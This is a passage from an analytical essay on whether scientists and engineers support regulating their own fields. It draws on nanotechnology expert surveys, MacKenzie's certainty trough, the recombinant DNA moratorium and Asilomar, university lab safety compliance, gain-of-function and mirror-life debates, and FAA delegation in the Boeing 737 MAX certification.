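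These findings are compatible, because Corley and her colleagues asked whether values matter among scientists at all, while Su and colleagues asked whether they matter as much as among the public. Suppose each step to the right on a four-step scale of economic views lowers support by 0.2 points among scientists and by 0.5 among the public. Conservatism would then predict opposition in both groups, but more strongly in the public.

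The effect of scientists' values could also appear weak because scientists differ so little politically. In Beaudrie and colleagues' survey, the average expert fell about halfway between "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal". Even if each step to the right had the same effect in both groups, political differences would explain less of the disagreement in a group whose members are mostly within one step of each other. Values may also act through the belief that regulation slows science. An economically conservative scientist may be quicker to expect harm from rules, and a model that includes this expectation would attribute some of ideology's effect to it.

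Su and colleagues found that perceived risk relative to benefit predicted views of regulation in both groups. This is consistent with the earlier null result for benefits, because a measure that combines risk and benefit can predict support even when only its risk component does.

The public favoured regulating academic nanotechnology more than the scientists did, but the two groups did not differ significantly on commercial nanotechnology. The scientists in Corley's survey also slightly preferred regulating commercial research over academic research. Commercial research is closer to the consumer, which is a good reason to regulate it more. But most of these scientists were academics, and Su and colleagues describe scientists as protective of their federal funding, so some of their apparent concern about risk may be an objection to rules that would bind them.

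### Trust and whether regulators are ready

In 2010, Beaudrie and colleagues (2013) surveyed three groups at different distances from nanomaterials: 114 American scientists and engineers who develop them, 86 who study their effects on health and the environment, and 54 regulators and government scientists. Respondents rated their agreement that federal agencies were "adequately prepared" to control the risks in 14 areas, from pharmaceuticals to industrial workplaces. In ten areas, all three groups disagreed on average that agencies were prepared. The only group to agree on average about any area was the developers, about computers and electronic devices.

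The researchers combined the answers into an index with an average of about zero and a standard deviation of about one. Developers averaged 0.21, health and environment scientists 0.02 and regulators −0.47. The regulators, most of whom worked in government, were thus the most sceptical of the agencies on average. The difference between developers and the health and environment scientists was small enough to be due to chance.

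With other traits equal, experts who trusted the agencies one standard deviation more rated their preparedness about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Trust was almost identical across the three groups, though, so it helps explain disagreements within a group, such as between two toxicologists, but not why regulators rated preparedness lower than developers did. More conservative experts also thought the agencies were better prepared, which is consistent with their lower support for new rules in Corley's survey.

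The belief that nanotechnology's risks are new and uncertain was the strongest predictor, with about twice the weight of trust. Beaudrie and colleagues think this belief accounts for much of the gap between regulators and developers. Their published averages contradict that explanation, since developers score highest on the belief (0.33) and regulators lowest (−0.40). Either the signs in the table are reversed or the explanation is wrong.

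Once the model included all of these beliefs, group membership no longer had a significant effect. Distance from the work may still matter. Nearly all the regulators worked for government and most of the developers were physical scientists in universities, so the model could not easily separate the effect of a person's role from that of their employer and training.

Experts' views on preparedness also don't show whether they support regulation. An expert who thinks an agency is unready might want to give it more money and power, or might want to give it no new duties. The regulators' pessimism is still informative because they do the regulating. Beaudrie and colleagues suggest that regulators know more about past failures and the limits of risk assessment. Regulators could also have an interest in describing their agencies as short of resources.

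### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed that insiders' doubts of this kind are common. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he argues that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it. Managers and users who are committed to the technology but depend on other people's knowledge of it are the most confident, and people who are alienated from it or committed to a rival are the most doubtful. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it and those who know nothing about it to be afraid. The "trough" is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, where confidence is highest.

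The idea came from MacKenzie's research on the guidance of nuclear missiles in the Cold War. Nobody could test a missile under the conditions of a nuclear war, so any figure for its accuracy was an inference from test flights. The people who produced the figures knew which assumptions the inference needed. Officials who planned around the missiles received the figures and had strong reasons to rely on them. Farthest from the work were supporters of bomber aircraft, such as Barry Goldwater, who made the missiles' supposed inaccuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

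The people who make a product can see uncertainty that managers don't. In a hypothetical case, a company sells an insulin pump whose low-battery alarm sounded correctly in all 300 tests.

- The designer knows that 300 successes do not rule out a serious fault. An alarm that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tests in a row about once in 20 attempts, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If patients' pumps run low 100,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate means 1,000 silent failures. She also knows that every test used a new battery.
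- The sales manager has a one-page summary that reads "300 tests, no failures". It is accurate, and he repeats it to hospitals with complete confidence.
- An outside critic, who advises a patients' group and prefers injections, has never seen the test data. He has read about deaths involving another company's pump and assumes this one is no better.

The three people fit MacKenzie's pattern, but each one's level of confidence has a different cause. The designer doubts the alarm because of what she knows about it, and the manager trusts it partly because that information was missing from the summary. The critic doubts it because of his opinion of pumps in general. Seeing the test data might make the critic more confident, but it would probably make the manager less confident.

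MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes a real device that involved a similar set of people. In the 1980s, researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER and set out to prove mathematically that its design matched its specification. *New Scientist* called it "the mathematically perfect chip". A businessman spent much of his limited capital on licensing the technology. Computer scientists in Cambridge and in Austin, Texas, then sharply criticised the claim of proof. Sales were far below expectations, and the businessman decided to sue the government for damages, but his company failed before the case reached a hearing.

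VIPER fits the trough only loosely. The businessman was confident early on, as one would expect of someone who depends on other people's knowledge. But the critics were computer scientists who could assess the proof, which arguably put them closer to the making of this knowledge than the businessman selling it. He also turned against the ministry after he lost money, although he was no further from the technical work than before. The designers set out to prove the chip correct because they did not trust ordinary testing to find every bug. They seem to have been hopeful about their own chip despite their doubts about microchips in general.

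### What would refute it

To test the trough fairly, researchers would ask everyone about the same claim, such as the chance that the pump's alarm fails within a year. They would also measure distance by something other than opinion, such as whether a person had handled the raw test results. If designers were as confident as managers, or if confidence steadily rose or fell with distance, the trough would not hold for that device.

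The outer end of the curve is the hardest part to test. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a post from an academic reading group, objects that the horizontal axis measures more than one thing. Views of missile accuracy also depended on which branch of the military someone served in, whether they were running for president and how they thought the Cold War could be won. If a researcher places people at the far end because they oppose the technology, the finding that they doubt it is circular.

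The nanotechnology surveys cannot show whether the trough exists, because they include few of the managers who are supposed to be most confident. Beaudrie and colleagues cite surveys in which leaders of nanotechnology companies reported high levels of uncertainty and risk. This is some evidence against the trough, but a real test would have to compare those leaders with their own engineers. Some commentators apply the trough to AI, where surveys of researchers provide a separate test.

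### Makers who stop seeing the danger

Familiarity can also make people less cautious. A chemist who has handled a powder for ten years without falling ill may stop thinking of it as hazardous, even if the disease it causes takes twenty years to appear. Makers also have grants, shares and reputations that depend on the technology, so they may play down a danger they recognize. Either effect could make the people closest to the work more confident than MacKenzie expects, or at least make them sound more confident in a survey.

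Beaudrie and colleagues cite research that found an optimism bias among people who develop nanomaterials, compared with those who study or manage the risks. They also report that industry leaders who perceived high risks nonetheless admitted not following cautious health and safety practices. These leaders seem to have got used to the danger rather than failed to notice it. Sundberg notes that Lahsen's work on climate science raises the question of whether experimentalists or modellers are better able to judge a model's performance. If experimentalists are, then the people who build something are not always the best placed to see its faults.

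Optimism among makers alone does not refute the trough, because the pump's designer could be more worried than her sales manager but less worried than a doctor who treats patients after pump failures. Comparisons with the public are even less clear. Siegrist and colleagues found that experts generally perceive less risk from nanotechnology than lay people do, while Scheufele and colleagues found that nanoscientists were more worried than the public about some health and environmental risks. Whether a group looks complacent depends on the risk and on the comparison group.

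Engineers who have doubts about their own product don't always support regulating it. The pump's designer may think a government inspector would understand the alarm less well than she does. Her company could also run more tests without a new law, and another 2,700 without a failure would lower the highest plausible failure rate from about 1% to about 0.1%.

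## Biologists and the preference for governing themselves

Molecular biologists in the 1970s based their policy on the belief that the people who make a technology can judge its dangers better than a government inspector can. They thought their field should restrain itself so that outsiders would not have to.

Scientists who believe in self-government may want to stop an experiment, even when stopping it harms their colleagues, but they want scientists to make the decision. Scientists who oppose all restraint want the experiment to go ahead. When a legislature considers a bill to restrict research, both groups oppose it, which makes them hard to tell apart. Voluntary commitments by AI labs raise the same difficulty.

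Biologists had some reason to expect self-government to work. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how many scientists feared they would lose their freedom when the American government began funding biomedical research on a large scale after the Second World War. But panels of fellow scientists judged the proposals, and researchers largely regulated themselves. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the later controversy over recombinant DNA. He calls the belief in scientists' right to regulate themselves the central theme of that controversy.

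### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The first objection to it came from within the field, as MacKenzie's certainty trough would suggest. At a workshop in June 1971, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg described her laboratory's plans for an experiment involving a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who heard about it there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

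Three years later, Berg led a National Academy of Sciences committee that made the same request of scientists throughout the world. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked them to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. For a wider class of work with animal DNA, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully, and they called for an international meeting.

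The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so the letter is a clear case of revealed support. The signatories conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

In the letter, Berg and colleagues accepted some role for government, asking the director of NIH to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. But NIH funded biologists and took their advice, so they could expect to write much of whatever it issued. A request to Congress or to a workplace safety agency would have given the decision to people they did not know.

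The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the moratorium but everyone observed it. Full compliance is impressive, but it was probably easier to achieve then than it would be now, because the moratorium lasted about seven months, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and anyone who violated it would have had trouble publishing.

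### Asilomar and the questions it left out

In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists and some lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the published statement of the meeting, gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with potential biohazards. Most participants wanted to return to work under terms they could defend in public. They agreed to resume research with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, and to hold off on the most dangerous ones.

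Some biologists wanted fewer conditions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now thought the moratorium should end. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg feared that any recommendations would become law. But the lawyers warned that courts could hold scientists liable for injuries, which seems to have made the undecided more willing to adopt strict rules of their own.

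The organisers kept the use of the technique for biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. This made agreement possible within four days. It also favoured the biologists present, who had expert knowledge of whether a microbe might escape from a laboratory but no special authority on whether anyone should redesign human beings. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist whom Fredrickson quotes, remembered that participants addressed basic questions "in great disorder" or did not confront them at all.

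The participants' expertise had limits even on the narrow question of escape. Fredrickson writes that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling dangerous microbes. Scientists of the period transferred cultures by mouth, with a cotton plug between their lips and the contents of the tube. Specialists in infectious disease might have drawn up different rules.

### From guidelines to law

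NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They required special laboratories for riskier work, prohibited some experiments and left much of the checking to committees at each university. Scientists wrote most of the text, but the guidelines were still regulation for anyone who took NIH money, who had to comply. Private companies could choose whether to follow them, and those that did were regulating themselves.

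The public argument grew worse after Asilomar. Fredrickson describes five years of hearings and town meetings, during which legislators drafted bills and opponents asked courts to forbid the research. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory, the city council halted the riskier experiments in 1976. A panel of residents then heard months of evidence and recommended letting the work proceed with extra precautions. The council agreed and in 1977 passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

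Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Biologists lobbied hard against them, and none became law. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and did so quickly in the early 1980s, after years of experiments had produced none of the feared outbreaks. The whole episode probably delayed the research by no more than two or three years.

Critics at the time thought that biologists' self-restraint had encouraged binding law rather than delayed it. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* argued that molecular biologists had inadvertently brought about the calls for regulation by raising the dangers themselves. The sequence of events supports this, since few legislators had heard of recombinant DNA before 1974, and afterwards they could cite its inventors as witnesses to the hazard. Cambridge also shows that lawmakers can adopt rules a profession has written for itself.

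The evidence that self-restraint held off a national law is weaker. Opponents of the bills could argue that the guidelines already provided a system, which must have helped them. But fear of the technique was fading by 1978, and the bills might have failed anyway. It seems most likely that the biologists' warnings created a demand for law that their guidelines then partly satisfied. The biologists did not get a system independent of the state, because NIH's control over grants gave the guidelines most of their force.

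Biologists who had governed their own research later had to share that role with regulators. Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes how the NIH committee on recombinant DNA struggled to define its job as other agencies moved to regulate the same experiments.

### Regret and defence

Watson became the best-known of the scientists who regretted supporting the restrictions. In 1978, he published an article called "Trying to Bury Asilomar". He had come to think that the dangers were imaginary and that the rules wasted time and money. Berg was less sure. When asked on television in March 1977 whether he had made the right decision, he said it was right "in that time and place" but that he did not know what he would do if he had to choose again, according to the magazine Distillations.

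In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg defended Asilomar, saying it had won the public's trust and so allowed the research to flourish. He doubted that a similar meeting would work for newer disputes, in which many scientists have commercial interests and people disagree about values as well as hazards.

Watson and Berg were partly judging different things. Watson complained that the restraint proved unnecessary, which nobody could have known in 1974 without doing some of the experiments. Berg argues that restraint earned trust, but the five years of lawsuits and angry hearings are evidence against that, at least in the short run. Fredrickson saw a deeper risk. He wrote that scientists had jeopardised the freedom their work depended on by restricting themselves voluntarily. A profession that admits some experiments need permission has to explain why it should be the one to grant it.

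### What life scientists say they would accept

More than a decade after Asilomar, Isaac Rabino surveyed genetic engineers about outside pressure on their work. American Scientist's *The Biotech Future* reports that among 430 American scientists in 1988–89, almost a quarter saw more harm than benefit in public attention. In a later survey, Rabino found American scientists increasingly optimistic about public acceptance and Europeans pessimistic. Public attention brings research funding as well as activists, regulation and court battles, so these answers do not measure opposition to rules. But they suggest that most American genetic engineers had not concluded from the 1970s that publicity was a disaster.

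The National Research Council's *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research* (2009) asked about rules directly. "Dual use" research has legitimate purposes but could help someone make a biological weapon, a possibility the organisers of Asilomar left off the agenda. In 2007, the American Association for the Advancement of Science emailed a random sample of 10,000 of its members in the life sciences, and 1,570 (16%) completed the questionnaire. The table gives the share who supported each of ten measures.

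| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| The lead researcher makes the first assessment of a project's potential for misuse | 87% |
| Professional societies have codes of conduct | 82% |
| Scientists formally assure their institution that they are assessing their work | 67% |
| Funders require applicants to attest that they have considered misuse | 60% |
| Institutions provide mandatory training | 55% |
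| Tighter restrictions on access to specific agents or toxins | 47% |
| Certification of researchers who do dual-use work | 42% |
| Institutions review relevant grant proposals before submission | 41% |
| Greater federal oversight | 26% |
| Restrictions on publishing findings because of their potential for misuse | 21% |

Respondents were less supportive of oversight when someone other than the researcher judged the work. Two-thirds would assure their institution that they had assessed their own work, but only 41% wanted the institution to review the proposal. Respondents were more willing to accept limits on materials than on knowledge. Some wrote that more government oversight would hold back the research needed to fight new diseases and bioterrorism.

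These scientists would tolerate more state involvement than the 26% figure suggests. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 34% of respondents (60 minus 26) supported compulsory attestations to funders without endorsing greater federal oversight. The federal government is the largest funder of American life science, so it would impose many of those attestations. In polls, Americans in general also show more support for particular rules than for regulation in the abstract.

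Although 82% of the scientists wanted their societies to have codes of conduct, 66% did not know whether the societies they belonged to already had one. Still, about 15% (260 of 1,744) said they had changed their behaviour because of the risk of misuse, for instance by dropping a project, ending a collaboration or withholding results, even though no rule required them to. A few also mentioned foreigners as a security risk, so part of this restraint may have been suspicion of particular colleagues.

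The National Research Council warned against generalising from these answers to all American life scientists. Researchers who already worked with dangerous agents may have been more likely to reply. They know the hazards best but also do most of the existing paperwork, so it is unclear which way their replies would bias the result.

More recent surveys concern synthetic biology, in which scientists design organisms or biological parts with new functions. Brossard (2016), in *Scientists and Synthetic Biology*, reported on 787 highly cited researchers. Most thought that lay people could bring valuable perspectives to discussions of research and that scientists should pay attention to the public's wishes. This differs greatly from the closed agenda of 1975, but scientists who listen to the public may still expect to make the decision themselves. Wirz, Howell and colleagues, in *Examining expertise*,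 note that little is known about which experts want lay people involved in decision-making. Howell, Scheufele and colleagues (2020), in *Scientists’ and the Public’s Views of Synthetic Biology*, examined both groups' views and called for more detailed research on how to accommodate the range of concerns on both sides.

### What happens to a rule in the laboratory

For *Governing the gap*, the sociologists Huising and Silbey spent six years at an American research university they call Eastern, observing what scientists do once a safety rule is in place. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had inspected Eastern's laboratories and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Nearly all were minor, but the inspection also found a serious failing, which was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. In a court settlement with the federal government, Eastern agreed to regulate itself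 by designing its own safety system within five years.

The university made professors responsible for safety in their laboratories and hired coordinators to help them, but the coordinators had little expert knowledge and the rules were vague. One checklist had a question about whether people stored chemicals "appropriately" but did not define the word. City rules required clear corridors, but the university's safety specialist could not say how many feet that meant, because he judged each corridor separately. An evacuation could ruin an experiment, so scientists pressed for an answer after a city inspector evacuated a building until its corridors were clear enough.

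The question of what scientists could pour down the sink shows how the coordinators turned a rule into a practice. They first compared notes at a weekly meeting and found that the specialists had given different laboratories conflicting advice. They then asked anyone who might know, including plumbers, scientists and one coordinator's spouse. Some scientists believed that equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away. That had once been true in certain buildings, and researchers had kept the habit when they moved to other buildings and had taught it to their students.

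Finally, the coordinators wrote one simple rule for everyone. Stickers above the sinks now list 11 categories of substance that may go down the drain, and a contractor collects everything else. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory. The coordinators agreed, but thought scientists were more likely to follow an imperfect rule they could read at the sink. Huising and Silbey call the result "close to compliant".

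Scientists who ignored a rule were a harder problem. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, record a facilities coordinator's half-joking account of how a complaint travels:

1. The laboratory's safety representative, often a student, talks to the person causing the problem.
2. If that fails, the representative goes to the professor in charge.
3. If the professor says "don't bother me", the department's coordinator joins in.
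4. If the professor says it again, they go to the head of department.
5. If the head fails too, the matter goes to the department's "all powerful" safety committee.

The joke was that the professors on the committee didn't want to be bothered either. In practice, staff settled most problems by talking to people and returning to check. Scientists resisted written records of small lapses, and the university agreed to keep none. One member of the planning group pointed out that someone could then get five spoken warnings from five people without anyone noticing a pattern.

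This arrangement protected research, but it also shielded professors from consequences. Huising and Silbey describe a case at the University of California, Los Angeles, where safety staff told a chemistry professor in 2008 that people in his laboratory were not wearing lab coats. Two months later, a 23-year-old technician, Sheri Sangji, suffered fatal burns while working without one. Prosecutors charged the professor, who avoided a trial by reaching a settlement in 2014.

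Some scientists at Eastern accepted oversight from outside their department. Silbey's *Why do laws need to be practical?* compares the university's biologists with its chemists. The two groups worked in adjoining buildings and together produced about 70% of the campus's hazardous waste. The biologists saw safety rules as a distraction from science. At one meeting, a biologist asked why they could not just refuse, and the others laughed. Once the university offered to pay for coordinators, the biologists wanted someone from the central administration, because a member of their own department would struggle to correct a senior professor.

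The chemists insisted on policing themselves. They already ran unannounced inspections twice a year, each conducted by a professor and a graduate student, and they regarded safety as part of being a good chemist. A 1990 federal rule had encouraged self-policing by requiring each laboratory to have an effective safety plan while leaving most of its content to the scientists.

Biologists preferred an outside enforcer, even though their field is famous for governing itself. Scientists may want to decide which experiments are acceptable but be glad to leave the waste labels to somebody else. Silbey attributes part of the difference between biologists and chemists to history, since chemists have built laboratories to contain fire and fumes for centuries, whereas molecular biology is young. But one department of each kind at one wealthy university is weak evidence about whole disciplines, and Sangji's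 fatal accident happened in a chemist's laboratory.

The EPA returned in the seventh year, declared Eastern compliant and ended the court's supervision. That verdict deserves some caution because safety staff had held a practice audit beforehand and deliberately chosen poorly performing professors for it, partly to reduce the chance that the real auditors would pick them. Huising and Silbey nonetheless conclude that the prospect of inspection was essential, and that self-regulation fails if it relies only on the goodwill of the people it governs. The coordinators also needed free time to investigate and managers who let them use it.

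### Dangerous pathogens and mirror life

The current dispute over pathogens concerns "gain-of-function" research, particularly experiments that could make a disease more contagious or more severe. Supporters say this work helps to anticipate pandemics, while critics say it could start one. At first, researchers followed the example of 1974. In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists announced a voluntary 60-day pause on some of their experiments, but the pause lasted about a year.

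The consensus among biologists did not last. In 2014, the Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists and other experts, urged a halt to the creation of potential pandemic pathogens and proposed a modern version of Asilomar. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules. The American government then suspended funding for some of these experiments until 2017. In 2023, a group of 156 virologists published an appeal against rules that would impede their research without making it safer.

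In May 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. Under the order, violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. Many virologists objected that its definition of such research was vague enough to cover ordinary work on vaccines and drugs. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright welcomed the order. He has long argued that an independent agency should oversee this research, because an agency that funds experiments has a conflict of interest in judging their safety. His objection to that conflict applies equally to the NIH guidelines of 1976, which most biologists regard as a success.

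Biologists are closer to agreement about mirror life. Many molecules in living things have a "handedness", like a glove, and a mirror organism would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. Nobody has built one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe. One of the 38, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

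Scientists disagree mainly about how early to stop. Mirror-image molecules might make longer-lasting medicines, and the 38 scientists did not want to prevent research on them. Other researchers worry that a broad prohibition would block that research anyway, while a narrow one might come too late. Holding back has required little sacrifice so far, because a mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away and few careers depend on making one. Virologists would give up grants, staff and years of work if they stopped their gain-of-function experiments, which may be why they have found it much harder to agree on a voluntary limit.

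## Aviation engineers who certify on the regulator's behalf

American aircraft engineers often apply the government's safety rules as part of their job, whereas the biologists at Asilomar wrote their own rules, partly to keep officials out of their laboratories. The government has had to approve new aircraft designs since the 1920s, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out most of the checks. These engineers may fully support a safety rule and still struggle to enforce it against their employer.

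### From a standard to a certificate

The sociologist John Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, studied type certification, the process by which the FAA approves a new design. One of his examples is the rule that a jet engine must withstand collisions with birds. Certification has four steps:

1. The FAA sets a standard, which states what the engine must withstand.
2. The manufacturer shows compliance. Its engineers run the engine at high speed, fire birds into it from a cannon and document the result.
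3. Someone acting for the FAA finds compliance, which means judging whether the evidence meets the standard. This person may be a government engineer but is often one of the manufacturer's own.
4. The FAA reviews the work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate for the design.

Each aircraft that a company builds to an approved design needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery. Company employees can issue these certificates too, if the FAA allows it.

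### From supervised designees to company units

For decades, the FAA chose each of these employees, or "designees", individually. The manufacturer usually nominated them, and the FAA trained them and oversaw their work. Downer describes a typical designee as a senior engineer with 15 to 20 years' experience who worked on the aircraft being certified. The FAA's two main branches had about three designees per member of their certification staff in 1980 and eleven in 1992. According to congressional auditors, designees were doing 90–95% of the regulatory work by 1993.

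In 2005 the FAA changed the system by introducing Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company to run its own certification unit, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Government auditors later found that this had greatly reduced the FAA's role in approving the people who act on its behalf. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, and its unit has about 1,000 members, whom the committee calls authorised representatives.

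Designees already did most of the work before 2005, so the main change was who supervised them. Authorised representatives who wanted to raise a concern often felt they had no clear route to a sympathetic person at the FAA, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

The FAA meant to delegate certification of low-risk, well-understood designs and stay directly involved in certifying new or safety-critical ones. For the 737 MAX, it had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks (32%) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

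### Judging engineers as well as aircraft

Downer shows that the bird test requires more judgement than it seems to. The birds must hit the engine at its most vulnerable point, so engineers first have to agree where that is, and that point can change with a bird's weight and speed. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots. Critics wanted 250, the speed limit at low altitude. The FAA replied that 200 knots puts the most stress on the fan blades, but the Air Line Pilots Association doubted this.

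Answering such questions takes what sociologists call tacit knowledge, a practical understanding that people gain by working closely on something and can't fully write down. Downer argues that FAA staff would lack this knowledge even with an unlimited budget, because they do not build aircraft. In 1989, an internal FAA review found that the agency had delegated practically all the certification of the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. Its staff did not know the system well enough to contribute to the tests or check the results.

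In Downer's account, the FAA copes by working out which engineers are competent and honest, then relying on their conclusions about the machine. He calls this "second-order" regulation. Officials learn engineers' reputations through constant contact, including gossip, and can tell when respected people have doubts about a design. They need to understand engineers' arguments, but they don't need to be able to design a wing. In 2004, auditors examined the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers and found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had instead taken courses in subjects like leadership and human relations.

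This explains well why some delegation is unavoidable. It is a weaker defence of company-run units, because the FAA has to rely on the company's judgement of its own staff. The FAA still makes some checks. According to Gates's *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary*, the FAA complained in 2021 that Boeing was appointing younger employees without the required expertise.

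Downer also criticises the FAA for presenting certification as impartial measurement, which hides choices that the public could reasonably debate. For instance, the FAA defines a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. This definition makes it harder to argue for smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, which could save lives in a crash.

### The arguments over delegation

The main argument for delegation is that the people who know a system best should judge it. But an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. Engineers can also know one component thoroughly but misjudge how it will affect the rest of the aircraft or its pilots.

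Delegation also saves the government time and money. Manufacturers pay the engineers, and because the engineers are already on site, a design does not have to wait for one of a limited number of officials. But the FAA needs staff to oversee the engineers, and auditors found in 2015 that it had no adequate method for deciding how many. They also found that its oversight often identified minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than serious hazards.

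Supporters of delegation also put some trust in professional pride. One engineer told Downer that everyone involved knew their own families would fly on the aircraft. That gives engineers a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't help them notice a mistake they haven't thought of. Pride may even make a team slower to accept that its design has a flaw.

Critics object that a designee answers to both the FAA and the employer who pays the salary. They call this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator. Several official investigations largely dismissed this concern on the grounds that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the FAA does. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 supports this argument. After a series of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options to buy it and few bought its successor. The company eventually had to merge with Boeing.

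Downer finds this reply credible but incomplete. A manufacturer that has staked its future on a new model also has reason to fear delay. If self-interest were enough to make aircraft safe, certification would be unnecessary.

### What the 737 MAX shows about delegation

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, faulty data from a single sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

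Some people at Boeing knew enough to see the danger of MCAS. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the system and judged the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found multiple cases in which authorised representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Representatives had tried to raise critical issues with the MAX inside Boeing. The engineers therefore had the knowledge that is supposed to justify delegating certification to them, but it did not reach the regulator.

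Candour mattered more than usual because MCAS was new to airliners and had no record in airline service. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2016) argues that regulators can know how reliable jetliners are in a way that they cannot with nuclear reactors, largely because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them enough to expose the faults.

The crashes were very costly for Boeing, consistent with the argument from self-interest, and by December 2019 it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage. But a company's interest in avoiding crashes only helps if the people in charge recognise the danger. The committee found that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. From MacKenzie's certainty trough, we would expect such confidence in managers who depend on other people's technical knowledge.

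Giving the certification work to government engineers might not have been enough to prevent the crashes. On two other issues, the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, some of the fault lay in the standards, and even a fully independent engineer might have approved the aircraft. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, still concluded that the FAA had delegated too much.

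### How much pressure Boeing's representatives reported

Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in November 2016, before either crash, and more than 520 took part. The House committee reports that 39% of those who responded had experienced what they considered undue pressure, and that 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In their comments, participants mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both an authorised representative and one of Boeing's subject experts.

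The committee's figures do not give a response rate because they leave out how many people Boeing invited to take the survey. Bloomberg reported that the survey covered employees working on a range of airliners, so the 39% does not describe the MAX alone.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% of respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. But according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted on a pilots' forum as *From WSJ*, 29% of respondents were concerned about the consequences of reporting pressure, although more than 80% were confident that procedures existed to deal with it.

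Boeing repeated the exercise in 2019 and 2022, and Aviation Week gives results for both years.

| Year | Replies | Experienced pressure or interference | Worried about consequences of reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | 60% of about 1,000 | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | 71% of about 1,000 | 13.9% | 24.1% |

Reports of interference fell by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2022. People who ignored the 2022 survey cannot account for the whole drop. Even if every one of them had experienced interference, the share for the entire unit would have been

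0.71 × 13.9% + 29% ≈ 39%,

which is still slightly below the 2019 result. A change in the questions could account for more of it. Boeing had run the earlier surveys itself, whereas an outside firm, Integrity Lab, ran the 2022 survey and worked with the FAA on the questions. The 2019 figure is also uncertain, since Gates gives it as 44%.

Fear of retaliation fell by only about a third. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who founded Integrity Lab, told Gates that respondents who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples. He described this as "lingering doubt" about whether the culture had really changed, and said around 20% of employees at a typical multinational report a similar fear. That comparison is not very reassuring, because most employees of multinationals don't act on a safety regulator's behalf. Mike Dostert, a retired FAA engineer, called the figure "a terrible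 result".

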